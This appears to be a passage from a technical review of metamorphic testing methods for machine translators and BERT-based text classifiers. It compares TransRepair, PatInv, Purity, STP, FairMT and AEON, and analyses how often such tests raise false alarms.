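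Some of TransRepair's mistakes come from comparing characters instead of meanings. *Shang wei* and *hai mei you* both mean "not yet" but have no characters in common, so switching between them can cause a false alarm. TransRepair also missed an inconsistency in which one translation had an extra *er*, meaning "but". A threshold of 0.963 allows one character in 28 to differ, and many news sentences are longer than 28 characters in Chinese. The same difference in a short sentence would fail the test.

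The problem also affects CAT, a successor to TransRepair that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described in *Improving Machine Translation Systems via Isotopic Replacement*. CAT uses BERT to choose replacement words but keeps TransRepair's similarity measures. Xie and colleagues attribute 72.5% of its false alarms on Google's Chinese translations to synonyms. Changes in word order cause other false alarms. In one pair of sentences about an app due for release "when everything is ready", Google put that clause in a different place in each translation. The meaning was the same, but CAT gave the pair a similarity of 37.8%.

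### What happened when TransRepair removed the inconsistencies

TransRepair can also rewrite inconsistent translations without changing the translator. It makes up to 16 variants of the sentence, translates them and chooses one translation to copy. "Black-box" repair chooses the translation most similar, on average, to all the others. "Grey-box" repair chooses the one to which the translator assigned the highest probability. Google Translate doesn't disclose these probabilities. TransRepair then replaces the new word's translation with the original word's, if the result passes some checks. This changed "a lot" to "very good" in the sentence about female students. According to the automatic scores, black-box repair removed 28% of Google's inconsistencies and 19% of Transformer's, and grey-box repair removed 30% of Transformer's.

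Two of the researchers compared the translations before and after repair. They judged the consistency of each pair and then, separately, whether each translation had become more or less acceptable, meaning reasonable to a human reader. The table totals their results for the three sets of repairs.

| | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (124 pairs) | 108 (87%) | 13 (10%) | 3 (2%) |
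| Acceptability (248 translations) | 67 (27%) | 161 (65%) | 20 (8%) |

The gap between 87% and 27% is a little misleading because the first is a percentage of pairs and the second is a percentage of single translations. If every inconsistent pair had one right and one wrong translation, and every repair corrected the wrong one, only half the translations would improve. But 27% is still far below half. The 67 improved translations belong to at most 67 pairs, so in at least 41 of the 108 pairs that became more consistent, neither translation became more acceptable.

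In many of those pairs, the two translations were probably about equally good before the repair, which only made them more alike. Counting each such inconsistency as a translation error would be a mistake. But "unchanged" doesn't always mean a translation was already right. A repair can replace one wrong translation with another that is just as bad, and the figures don't show how often this happened.

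Some translations became worse because the repair occasionally lowers quality to make translations consistent, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Black-box repair is especially prone to this because it works somewhat like a majority vote. If most variants contain the same mistake, the repair can copy it into the one translation that was right. Of the 20 translations that became worse, 14 were translations of the original sentences, which are the ones a user would receive. Among translations of the original sentences, 26% improved and 11% became worse.

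### Other evidence on inconsistency and error

A more direct test is to check the pairs that TransRepair reports for translation errors. He, Meister and Su (2020) did this in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, using the 200 CNN sentences from their SIT experiment. Their version of TransRepair reported 180 pairs across Google and Bing. Of these, 113 (63%) contained an error, and in the rest both translations were correct.

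Sun and colleagues could not release their code because of industrial confidentiality, so He, Meister and Su rebuilt TransRepair from its description, with advice from its main author. A similarity threshold of 0.9 gave them fewer word pairs than Sun and colleagues had reported, so they lowered it to 0.8. The lower threshold may have let in less suitable replacements and caused more false alarms.

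However, 63% may be too high an estimate of how often an inconsistency points to an error, because any error in either translation counted, as it did for SIT's accuracy.

People can also disagree about whether a difference is a problem. When He and colleagues tested their own method, Bing wrote the "Ruth" in Ruth Bader Ginsburg's name with different Chinese characters in two translations. They counted this as a false alarm because both versions are correct. Under Sun and colleagues' rule about proper names, it would have been a real inconsistency.

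In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) trained two models, an older recurrent network and a Transformer, to translate between German and English. They made small edits to sentences, such as deleting an adverb or changing a number, and checked what else changed in the translation. They asked people about these changes and about translation quality separately.

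One edit changed the number in a book title, "97 Orchard", to 101. The rest of the translation changed too. "The US" became "the United States", and an author who "talks about" a subject now "writes about" it, but the people judging the translations saw no difference in quality. Another edit, which did make the translation worse, changed 43 elderly passengers to 45 in a sentence about a coach accident. The translation had been correct about the passengers, but now it described "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

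In a sample of 400 cases, people judged 29% of the changes in the recurrent network's translations to be unexpected and found a difference in quality in 26% of the variations. For the Transformer, the figures were 32% and 19%. The percentages may have slightly different bases, but they suggest that many of the Transformer's unexpected changes were harmless. A difference in quality doesn't prove an error, since one of two acceptable translations can be better than the other.

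### When inconsistency is a defect in itself

Sun and colleagues argue that inconsistency matters even when neither translation is wrong. It can confuse users, and it can be unfair, as when "good research" becomes "a lot of research" only in the sentence about women. This example doesn't quite make their point, because "a lot" is a wrong translation of "good" and would still be an error if it also appeared in the sentence about men.

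In a better example, each translation would be acceptable on its own. English "you" can be either "vous" or the more familiar "tu" in French. Suppose a translator used "vous" in a request addressed to a man and "tu" in the same request addressed to a woman. Either choice might be fine, so someone checking one sentence at a time would find no fault. But a translator that did this regularly would address women less respectfully, and only comparing the outputs would reveal it.

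Inconsistency can also matter when the same person reads both translations. If a translated contract uses two different words for the tenant, a reader might think it means two people. But TransRepair compares translations of separate versions of a sentence, and most users see only one of them. If one has *shang wei* and the other *hai mei you*, nobody is likely to be confused or treated unfairly.

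Judging unfairness also depends on whether the group named in the sentence caused the difference. Translations can change after almost any edit, so a difference between "men" and "women" in one pair may have nothing to do with gender. Sun and colleagues' second pair, with male and female students, makes a coincidence less likely, but they didn't check whether a neutral edit would have the same effect.

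Zeyu Sun and three colleagues later built FairMT, a tool that makes this check, and described it in *Fairness Testing of Machine Translation Systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). FairMT puts names associated with different genders or countries into the same sentence and looks for large differences in meaning between the translations. When it finds one, it replaces words that have nothing to do with gender or nationality. If one of these replacements also causes a large difference, FairMT attributes the original difference to poor translation and discards the case.

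A Transformer model translated a sentence saying that a person's embarrassment revealed unexpected incompetence. It translated "incompetence" as great ability when the person was called Lance, but correctly when the person was called Julie. FairMT discarded this apparent case of sexism because changing "this embarrassment" to "such embarrassment" in the sentence about Lance also produced the correct translation.

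The check removed 29% to 47% of the suspected cases, depending on the translator and on whether the names differed by gender or country. People then judged samples of the remaining cases. At one of the middle thresholds, they called 32 of 50 gender cases discriminatory for Google Translate, 16 of 50 for T5 (a Google language model that the researchers had adapted for translation), and 10 of 50 for the Transformer. In most of the other cases, the translations differed in meaning but didn't treat either gender unfairly.

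Google's differences also tended to favour men. In a sample at the loosest threshold, the sentence with a male name had the better translation in 71% of cases. The Transformer's split was close to even, which looks more like general instability than bias against one gender.

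## Translation tests that change the meaning, move a phrase or remove one

If a translator gives two different sentences the same translation, SIT measures a distance of 0 and TransRepair a similarity of 1, so neither reports anything. *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (Gupta, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed PatInv, a tool that tests for such cases. It uses a difference relation, under which sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation.

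Two other methods keep an equivalence relation but change much more than one word of the input. Purity takes a phrase out of its sentence and translates it separately. Syntactic tree pruning (STP) removes words around the core of a sentence.

### PatInv: different meanings, same translation

One of the 200 CNN sentences from the SIT experiment describes the situation at the southern US border as "now a near system wide meltdown". PatInv replaced "meltdown" with "development", and Google Translate gave both sentences the same incorrect Hindi translation, which ends "is now a nearby system". Google Translate had left out the last word, so changing it made no difference.

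Like SIT, PatInv hides one word at a time and uses BERT to fill the gap. But PatInv can't accept synonyms as replacements, as SIT can, because two sentences with the same meaning may well share a translation. It therefore looks up each suggestion in online dictionaries and discards synonyms. It also discards other forms of the original word and words for a type of the original thing, such as "hatchback" for "car". It parses both English sentences and keeps the new one only if the parse trees differ only in the replaced word. Then it translates both sentences and reports a violation if the translations are identical, character for character.

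A program can check without error whether two translations are identical, so a false alarm means either that the change to the sentence didn't change its meaning or that the same translation is correct for both meanings.

About 24,000 altered sentences passed PatInv's filters. Google gave only 1.3% of them the same Chinese translation as the original sentence, and Bing gave 1.4% the same translation. Gupta and colleagues also tested translation into Hindi. The counts below are sums of their results.

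| Translator and target language | Violations reported | Judged correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Hindi | 131 | 84 | 64% |
| Google, Chinese | 303 | 182 | 60% |
| Bing, Hindi | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Bing, Chinese | 338 | 183 | 54% |
| **All** | **799** | **452** | **57%** |

An earlier short paper with the same title, by Gupta (2020) alone, gave a precision of 45.3% on Google Translate.

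Some false alarms came from sentences that BERT had garbled, such as "They leaves out that the pilots were not trained to handle it." Others came from words that added little to the meaning. For example, cyber threats "aimed at the heart of democracy" and "posed at the heart of democracy" got the same Hindi translation, which was reasonable. An optional filter removes pairs that a language model rates as very similar in meaning. At its mildest setting, it raised precision for Chinese from 57% to about 65% but also removed about a third of the correct reports.

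### When one translation is right for both sentences

Hindi has one word, *kal*, for "yesterday" and "tomorrow", just as Finnish has one word for "he" and "she". The verb usually shows which is meant. But in "The minister read the agenda for yesterday's meeting", the verb describes the reading, not the meeting, so replacing "yesterday's" with "tomorrow's" leaves the ordinary Hindi translation unchanged. A careful human translator might add a date, but few people would call a translation without one an error.

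The precision figures may include false alarms like this one, counted as correct reports. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a word, they counted a report as correct if the new sentence was valid and differed in meaning from the original. They decided which of the two sentences had the wrong translation only after that. On a strict reading of this procedure, the two meetings would count as a translation error. They don't say how many of the 452 correct reports, if any, were of this kind.

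(One of their filters probably helps here by accident. They discard pairs such as "say" and "said" because both are forms of one verb. Chinese verbs don't change with tense, so many of these pairs would have had the same correct translation.)

A second version of PatInv deletes a word or phrase instead of replacing it. When PatInv removed "months" from "Three months later, Holmes was indicted", Google's Chinese translation still included "three months later". Gupta and colleagues called this a false alarm because Google had filled in the missing word. But they counted a very similar case as an error, in which PatInv removed "European" from "European Union" and Google put it back. A good translator should arguably restore an obviously missing word in both cases.

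### Changes of meaning that the translator ignores

PatInv is good at finding omissions. If a translator leaves out a word, almost any replacement for that word exposes the omission.

PatInv can also expose a translator that produces a more likely sentence instead of translating the one it received. In a CNN sentence saying that the South "has emerged as a hub" of car manufacturing, PatInv replaced "emerged" with "died". Google's Chinese translation still said that the South had become a hub.

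Mistranslations are harder for PatInv to find, because the replacement has to match the wrong meaning. Gupta and colleagues mention the Norwegian team at the 2018 Winter Olympics, whose cooks used Google Translate to order 1,500 eggs in Korean and received 15,000. PatInv could have caught this by replacing "1500" with "15000", since both would have had the same translation. Replacing it with "1600" would presumably not have revealed the error, and BERT might never suggest "15000".

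PatInv also misses an error when the translator ignores a change of meaning but alters something else. Even a different comma makes the two translations differ, so the test passes.

### Purity: one phrase in two contexts

SIT and PatInv keep most of a sentence fixed and change a word in it. Purity, a tool by Pinjia He and colleagues, instead keeps a phrase fixed and changes the text around it. It assumes that a noun phrase should have similar translations wherever it appears. The idea comes from programming, where a function is referentially transparent if it always returns the same value for the same argument. A square root function has this property, but a function that prints the time doesn't.

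Purity uses a constituency parser to find noun phrases. It ignores phrases of more than ten words. It also ignores those with fewer than three words that carry meaning (so "the" and "of" don't count), because short phrases are more likely to be ambiguous. It translates each remaining phrase alone, then compares the result with the translation of the full sentence and of any longer noun phrase that contains the phrase.

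Finding the phrase inside the longer translation would be difficult, so Purity only checks whether its words are there:

d(p, c) = |B(p) \ B(c)|

Here p is the translation of the phrase, c is the translation of the longer text, and B lists the words in a translation, including repeats but ignoring order. The backslash means "in the first list but not in the second", so d counts the words of p that are missing from c. For Chinese, each character counts as a word. Purity reports a pair if d is above a threshold.

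For example, Bing correctly translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" (*Bad Blood* is a book about Elizabeth Holmes). But its translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie. Three of the nine characters in the first translation don't appear in the second, so the distance is 3. The missing characters stand for "one", a counting word for films, and half of "based on". Purity therefore reports the pair, but it doesn't detect the change in meaning. If Bing had kept all nine characters in a nonsensical order, the distance would have been 0.

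The measure also ignores anything extra in the longer translation. If the translator adds something there, Purity can detect it only when the longer text is itself a phrase inside an even longer text.

Purity found 335 usable phrases in 139 of the 200 CNN sentences and made 620 pairs from them. With a threshold of 0, it reported 194 pairs for Google and 226 for Bing, and 79% of the Google pairs and 78% of the Bing pairs contained a translation error. With a threshold of 2, precision rose to 97% for Google and 92% for Bing, but only 122 reports remained across both translators. As with SIT, a report counted as correct if either translation contained any error.

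### Phrases that depend on their context

He and colleagues checked all 335 phrases by hand and judged that 319 (95%) should have similar translations in different contexts. The other 16 were mistakes by the parser. In a sentence about car production "by foreign makers thanks to lower manufacturing costs", the parser picked out "foreign makers thanks", which Google translated as if the makers were thanking someone.

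But two similar translations can word the same phrase differently and both be correct. Of the 89 false alarms at a threshold of 0, six came from the parser and one from the spelling of a name. Most of the rest came from alternative translations. For instance, Bing translated "parts" in "other parts of the world" as *difang* in one translation and *diqu* in the other, and both are correct.

The meaning of a phrase can also depend on its context. A translator that sees only "the tall white crane" may reasonably choose the Chinese word for the bird. In "The tall white crane lifted the steel beams into place", it should choose the word for the machine. Both translations are right, but the character for the bird is missing from the second, so Purity reports a violation at a threshold of 0. Requiring three meaningful words makes this problem less common but does not eliminate it.

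In languages with grammatical case, a phrase's words can change even if its meaning doesn't. German for "the tired old man" is "der müde alte Mann", but "I know the tired old man" is "Ich kenne den müden alten Mann". Three of the phrase's four words don't appear in the sentence, so even a threshold of 2 would not prevent a false alarm. Chinese nouns and adjectives have no case endings, so He and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem, though they warn that the structure of some languages may break their assumption. Reducing German words to their dictionary forms before comparing them would solve most of this, but the tool would then miss errors in the endings.

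Purity can find errors that stay the same in every one-word variant of a sentence. Google translated "chummy" when given the phrase "chummy bilateral talks" on its own, but left the word out when translating the full sentence from CNN. If Google also left it out whenever another word in the sentence was replaced, SIT and TransRepair would miss the error.

Purity also finds errors that occur only when the translator is given a phrase alone. For example, Bing translated "approval on two separate occasions" as "approve two separate occasions". Such errors matter more to people translating headlines or menus, where fragments are common, than to readers of news articles, who would rarely need to translate a fragment.

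### STP: removing context

STP also compares a longer text with a shorter one, but the shorter one is usually still a sentence. In *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, Quanjun Zhang and colleagues observed that machine translators do better on simple sentences than on complex ones. They assumed that removing context should not affect the translation of what remains.

STP parses the English sentence and identifies its core, which is the subject and verb with any object or complement. In "The new mayor quietly closed the old library in March", the core is "The mayor closed the library". STP may remove "new", "quietly", "old" and "in March", and it makes a new test sentence after each removal. It must remove some words together, since removing only "March" would leave "in" with nothing after it. To write the removal rules, Zhang and colleagues studied the parse trees of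 1,000 news sentences and decided for each type of relation whether STP could remove the word, had to keep it, or had to remove other words with it.

In a sample of 200 sentences shortened by STP's rules, 191 were grammatical and made sense, compared with 3 of 200 sentences shortened by deleting words at random.

STP then counts the characters in the shorter translation that are missing from the longer one, using Purity's measure. In "It's a very, very difficult path for central banks to tread right now", Google left out "to tread right now". When STP removed "central", the missing words appeared in the translation, which gave the pair a large enough distance for STP to report it. (CAT found this error too, by changing "path" to "line".)

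This measure is good at detecting omissions, which made up 41% of the errors STP found in Google's translations and 44% of those in Bing's. STP can also find a wrong word that stays in the translation after every replacement, as in the "affecting" scene that SIT missed.

Zhang and colleagues tested STP on their 1,200 news sentences, and precision depended heavily on the threshold:

| Distance needed for a report | Google: precision | Bing: precision |
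|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| More than 6 | 80.9% (1,261 of 1,558) | 84.3% (1,142 of 1,355) |
| More than 12 | 96.2% (50 of 52) | 92.8% (64 of 69) |

At the lowest threshold, shown in the top row, a report was no more likely to contain an error than an original sentence picked at random. The same calculation as for SIT gives error rates for the original sentences of about 69% for Google and 77% for Bing. The comparison is rough, because many reports pair two shortened sentences, which are probably easier to translate. At a threshold of 6, STP does better than random selection on both systems.

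### When the removed words fixed the meaning

STP may shorten "The pitcher of lemonade was too heavy", which is about a jug, to "The pitcher was too heavy", which could just as well be about a baseball player. A French translator might correctly write "La carafe de limonade était trop lourde" for the first and "Le lanceur était trop lourd" for the second. Three words of the shorter translation are missing from the longer one: the noun, and the article and adjective that agree with it. STP would therefore report a violation at any threshold below 3.

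Zhang and colleagues found a milder case in the phrase "the owner of Carrier". Carrier is an air-conditioning company, and the phrase has a specific Chinese translation that means the owner of a company. "The owner" alone has several translations, and a translator can't know which one the missing words would have required. Zhang and colleagues suggest a dictionary of alternative translations to prevent such false alarms. But the words for a jug and a baseball player are never interchangeable in the same context, so a dictionary that accepted both would also hide real errors.

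The removal rules cause other false alarms. STP removed "of the WTO" from "China is not the litmus test of the WTO or the world trade". This left "China is not the litmus test or the world trade", which no translator could be expected to get right.

### How much the methods overlap

Zhang and colleagues ran all these methods on their 1,200 sentences, translated into Chinese, and counted the wrong translations each method found. They also identified the errors that only one of the five methods in the table found. Here STP is set to its lowest threshold.

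| Method | Precision (Google / Bing) | Wrong translations found, both systems | Found by no other method | Mistranslated originals found (Google / Bing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatInv | 61.0% / 37.1% | 732 | 713 (97%) | 2% / 1% |
| Purity | 42.0% / 45.4% | 984 | 727 (74%) | 19% / 18% |
| STP | 64.5% / 65.4% | 10,173 | 9,392 (92%) | 73% / 75% |
| SIT | 58.0% / 62.3% | 469 | 293 (62%) | 12% / 11% |
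| CAT | 61.1% / 66.1% | 3,548 | 2,894 (82%) | 58% / 54% |

Purity's precision is much lower here than the 79% and 78% in its own paper. On the 200 older CNN sentences, it was 70% for Google and 64% for Bing, but on the 1,000 newer ones it was 37% and 42%. One possible reason is that He and colleagues chose their limits on phrase length by trying many values on a single set of sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because PatInv and SIT also did worse on the newer sentences.

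Of the 14,837 wrong translations that the five methods found, about 94% were each found by only one method. Much of this separation arises because each method makes its own test sentences. A method that never produced the sentence containing "has died as a hub", for example, can't find an error in its translation. The same problem affects Gupta and colleagues' report that SIT and TransRepair found only 36 of PatInv's 431 wrong Chinese translations.

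Comparing how many mistranslated originals each method found is fairer, since every method started from the same sentences. STP found about three quarters of the originals that Google and Bing had mistranslated, far more than PatInv, Purity or SIT. It also produced more than 30,000 reports for Google alone, or over 25 for each original sentence, while Purity produced 1,377 and PatInv 876. At this threshold, reading the 1,200 original translations would be quicker than reading STP's reports.

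PatInv found almost none of the mistranslated originals. Nearly all the errors it found were in sentences that BERT had altered, often into something unlikely. A tester would therefore learn little from PatInv about whether a particular article was translated well. It is more useful for checking whether a translator turns unexpected statements, such as news that a manufacturing hub has died, into more familiar ones.

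## Test sentences whose right answer changed: the AEON study

Some of the false alarms in tests of translators came from bad test sentences, such as one where BERT had replaced "on the way" with "on the fact". Bad test sentences are an even bigger problem for classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories. If changing a word also changes the right category, a classifier that gives the new right answer appears to have failed.

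Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often this happens. They asked people to read 500 altered texts on which a classifier had supposedly failed, and found that the right answer had changed in 44% of them. The team, which included Pinjia He, who had worked on SIT, PatInv and Purity, also built a tool called AEON to filter out such texts automatically. They describe the study as the first to explore the quality of test cases for language software, but researchers working on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail) had published similar checks since 2020.

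### Four ways to alter a text

Each test starts with a text from a public dataset and its label, which is the right answer for that text. A testing technique changes some of the words, on the assumption that the label still applies, and reports an error if the classifier's answer to the new text differs from the label. This works like an equivalence relation, except that the new answer is compared with the label instead of the classifier's answer to the source input.

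| Technique | How it alters a text |
|---|---|
| GA (genetic algorithm) | Tries random combinations of replacement words that are close to the originals in meaning |
| BAE | Finds the words that matter most to the classifier's answer and replaces them with BERT's suggestions |
| PSO (particle swarm optimization) | Searches for a good combination of replacements from a database of word meanings |
| CheckList | Picks words at random and makes simple changes, such as expanding "isn't" or swapping one name for another |

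GA, BAE and PSO are adversarial attacks, which search for a replacement that makes the classifier's answer wrong. CheckList makes its changes without searching.

Huang and colleagues applied each of the four techniques to 400 originals from each of five datasets, producing 8,000 variants. One dataset contains film reviews and another restaurant reviews, and the classifier decides whether each review is positive or negative. Two are for natural language inference. The last contains pairs of questions from Quora, and the classifier decides whether the two questions mean the same thing. The classifiers, all based on BERT, gave an answer that differed from the label on 3,262 variants (41%).

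Huang and colleagues took 100 of these reported errors from each dataset. Three native English speakers with degrees judged each one. They rated from 1 to 5 how similar the variant was in meaning to the original and how natural it sounded, then did the classifier's task themselves and rated how hard it was. Huang and colleagues took the majority's answer as the right one and called the report a false alarm if that answer differed from the original label. Two more experienced annotators rechecked the doubtful cases, including 66 in which people had chosen a new label but still rated the two texts as similar in meaning.

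### What the annotators found

Besides the 44% that were false alarms, 71% of the variants had changed in meaning and 57% sounded unnatural. Only 15% had neither problem.

In one film review, PSO changed "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork", which changed the right answer to "positive". In a less direct case, the premise "British action wouldn't have mattered" contradicts the hypothesis "British action would have made a big difference". BAE replaced "British" with "Welsh" in the premise only, which changed the right label to neutral.

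BAE also replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about whether to leave an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged". The two words are synonyms only in the legal sense of "charged". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) describes the same kind of mistake in PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from a dictionary and often picks one for the wrong sense of the word.

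The 44% is a share of the reported errors, although the abstract of *AEON* describes it as a share of all generated test cases. Huang and colleagues also write that only 1,435 of the 8,000 variants triggered real errors. But 1,435 is 44% of the 3,262 reported errors, so it must be the estimated number of false alarms, and the number of real errors would be about 1,830.

Even as a share of reported errors, 44% may be a little high. Natural language inference has three labels, so a classifier can still be wrong about a variant whose correct label has changed. If the correct label changes from entailment to neutral and the classifier answers "contradiction", Huang and colleagues' rule counts this as a false alarm even though the classifier is wrong.

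People also sometimes disagree with the labels of unaltered texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the expected label to 89% of the original texts and 72% of the adversarial ones. The alterations therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the adversarial texts.

Some mistakes probably go the other way. Huang and colleagues give an example of a good variant with the premise "A man under a running shower with shampoo in his hair". BAE changed the hypothesis from "A man is taking a shower" to "A man is taking a bath". Some people call any wash a bath, but for others the new hypothesis is false, and a classifier that rejects it would be right.

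### How a few bad variants cause many false alarms

A technique can produce mostly valid variants and still report mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a classifier with two labels is right about every source input. A tester makes 1,000 variants of those inputs, and 5% of them change the right answer. The classifier's answer changes on 5% of the valid variants, where it should have stayed the same, and on 90% of the invalid ones, where it should have changed.

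| | Right answer unchanged | Right answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 950 | 50 |
| Share on which the classifier's answer changes | 5% | 90% |
| Violations | 47.5 | 45 |

On average, 47.5 violations are faults and 45 are false alarms. The false alarms are 5% of the variants but 49% of the violations, because the classifier's answer is much more likely to change when the right answer changes.

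The proportion of false alarms rises as the classifier improves. If its answer changes on only 1% of the valid variants, there are 9.5 faults but still 45 false alarms, so 83% of the violations are false. Riccio and Tonella found this pattern in an experiment (*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, 2022). Among artificial inputs that made a system misbehave, people judged more to be invalid when the system was good than when it was poor.

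Searching for a variant that changes the classifier's answer makes false error reports more common. Suppose a classifier is always right and each variant independently has a 5% chance of changing the right answer. Testing one random variant per source text would falsely report errors on 5% of the texts. A search that can try 20 variants of each text, and needs only one to change the answer, would falsely report errors on about 64% of them (1 − 0.95²⁰).

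A real attack such as BAE starts by replacing the words that most influence the classifier's answer. In a film review, these are often the words that express the reviewer's opinion, such as "frustrating", and replacing them is especially likely to change the right answer.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found an even higher rate of bad test cases than Huang and colleagues did. They used 14 attack methods to build a benchmark and had five people label each example. At least four of the five chose the original label for only about 10% of the examples. The other 90% included ambiguous texts as well as texts whose right answer had changed.

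The way Wang and colleagues selected examples may have contributed to this. They made each example to fool one of three models and kept it only if it also fooled the other two, because they wanted examples that exposed weaknesses common to all three. But if the right answer to a text has changed, good models should all give a different label from the old one, so such a text is quite likely to pass this check.

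### How AEON scores a variant

AEON gives each variant a score for similarity of meaning and a score for naturalness. To calculate the first, it finds the words that differ from the original and takes a patch of text around each, normally five tokens with the changed one in the middle. BERT or a similar model turns the patches into vectors, and AEON calculates the cosine similarity between each patch and its counterpart in the original. It does the same for the two whole texts, then combines the results:

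similarity = 0.1 × lowest patch + 0.2 × average patch + 0.7 × whole text

AEON uses patches because most of the words in the two texts are identical, so comparing the whole texts can hide an important change. Comparing only the changed words would also be unreliable, since "charged" and "indicted" are similar out of context. The vectors from a model like BERT depend on the surrounding words, so "charged" near "iPhone" and "plugged" should get a different vector from "charged" in a report about a crime.

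For example, suppose a technique changes two words of a long review. One patch has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and the whole texts have a similarity of 0.95. The score is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.855. This is below AEON's threshold for sentiment, 0.87, so AEON rejects the variant. It would have accepted the variant if it had applied the same threshold to the whole-text similarity alone.

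In a real case, PSO changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece". The score was 0.58, which Huang and colleagues credit to the patches. But with only one changed word, the lowest patch is also the average patch, so the patch has a total weight of 0.3 in the score. Unless the patch's similarity was negative, the whole-text similarity was at most 0.83, so the change evidently affected the whole-text comparison a good deal even without the patches.

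To score naturalness, AEON hides each token of the variant in turn and uses BERT to estimate the hidden token's probability from the rest. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average, and the variant passes if it scores above 0.21. The "terrible" sentence passed with 0.22, which seems fair because its English is correct.

The heavy weight on the lowest probability helps catch a single absurd word in an otherwise ordinary sentence. It could also penalize an unpredictable surname. If the least probable token has a probability of 0.01, the average must be above 0.51 for the variant to pass.

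### How well the filter worked

Huang and colleagues compared AEON's similarity and naturalness scores with people's ratings. For similarity, the average area under the curve was 0.74, which means that if one variant has kept its meaning and another hasn't, AEON scores the first higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The area was 0.84 for restaurant reviews but only 0.63 for Quora questions. AEON did better on average than the other measures they tried, such as BLEU, although on the Quora questions a measure based on which of the classifier's neurons were active reached 0.76. For naturalness, AEON's average was 0.63.

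(They also report an average correlation of 0.92 between the similarity scores and people's ratings. That is surprisingly high next to an area of 0.74, which is the more relevant figure for deciding whether to discard a particular variant.)

Filtering 500 reported errors with AEON reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%. The average rating for similarity of meaning rose from 2.6 to 3.4, and for naturalness from 2.9 to 3.3. AEON's thresholds seem to have been chosen using the same annotated texts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

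Huang and colleagues don't say how many of the 500 reports passed the filter, so it is hard to tell how many real faults it discarded. Before filtering, there were about 220 false alarms and 280 faults. If AEON kept 200 reports, 26% of them false alarms, about 148 would be faults, and the filter would have discarded the other 132, nearly half of all the faults. If it kept 350, it would have discarded only about 20 faults.

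Losing faults matters less if the variants are for training, because a developer can take only the best ones. Huang and colleagues added variants to the training data of a film review classifier. The variants that AEON ranked highest made the classifier more accurate and harder to attack than the same number chosen at random did.

### A similar meaning and the same answer

AEON measures whether a variant has kept its meaning, but a report is a false alarm only if the right answer has changed. In Huang and colleagues' sample, 71% of variants had changed in meaning but only 44% had a new right answer, so at least 27% had changed in meaning and kept the same right answer. The classifier got these wrong, so they were real faults. A filter that removed every variant whose meaning had changed would have discarded them, losing at least 48% of all the faults in the sample.

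Huang and colleagues recognize that whether an edit changes the right answer depends on the task. They compare "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" with a version in which the viewer watched it "at cinema". The sentiment is the same, but if the two sentences are premises for the hypothesis "I went out for the movie", the label changes from contradiction to entailment. AEON therefore sets a separate threshold for each task, at 0.87 for sentiment, 0.90 for inference and 0.91 for question pairs.

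Separate thresholds limit how much a text may change, but they don't account for which changes matter. In BERT's embeddings, "reject" and "accept" have a similarity of 0.85, while "Tom" and "Jack" have a similarity of 0.98. Replacing "accept" with "reject" can reverse the sentiment of a text, but replacing "Tom" with "Jack" rarely does. In an inference task, however, replacing "Tom" with "Jack" in only the premise can remove all support for a hypothesis about Tom. A similarity threshold strict enough to exclude this swap would also exclude many harmless ones.

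In unusual cases, a variant can keep its meaning but need a different label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that decides whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the right answer.

Morris and colleagues also showed how much an attack's success can depend on loose limits on its changes. They asked people whether TextFooler, which replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier fails, preserved the meaning of the texts it changed. The average answer was 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so people were generally unsure. They then added a grammar checker and required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences. The average rating rose to about 4, or "agree", but the attack succeeded on only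 5% to 15% of texts, depending on the dataset, instead of 85% to 95%.

Some of the lost successes may have been real errors, because people accept many replacements that score below these limits, as Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Even so, they are much more critical of the attacks than Morris and colleagues. People who saw individual replacements with a few words of context rated only 24% of TextFooler's and 3% of BAE's as at least somewhat preserving the meaning. BAE did this badly even though it requires a sentence similarity of 0.936.

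Most attacks replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every replacement in a successful attack was acceptable. If 24% of replacements are acceptable and an attack makes two, the probability that both are acceptable is 0.24², or about 6%. Using this method, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve the meaning.

This is far higher than Huang and colleagues' 44%, but the two figures measure different things. If a restaurant review is altered so that it describes a hotel, its meaning has changed and it fails Hauser and colleagues' test. But if the review is still a complaint, a classifier that labels it positive is still wrong.

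### Checking variants with newer language models

The attacks and classifiers in these studies are now several years old, so the 44% figure is weak evidence of the error rate of a test written today. Large language models have since made it easier to write fluent variants and to check them.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use a filter with the same two aims as AEON. An inference model estimates the probability that the original entails the variant and the probability that the variant entails the original. Both must be above 0.08. The filter checks both directions because a variant that leaves out half of a review may still follow from the original, but the original doesn't follow from the variant. The filter also rejects a variant if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model, is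 more than about 35% higher than the original's.

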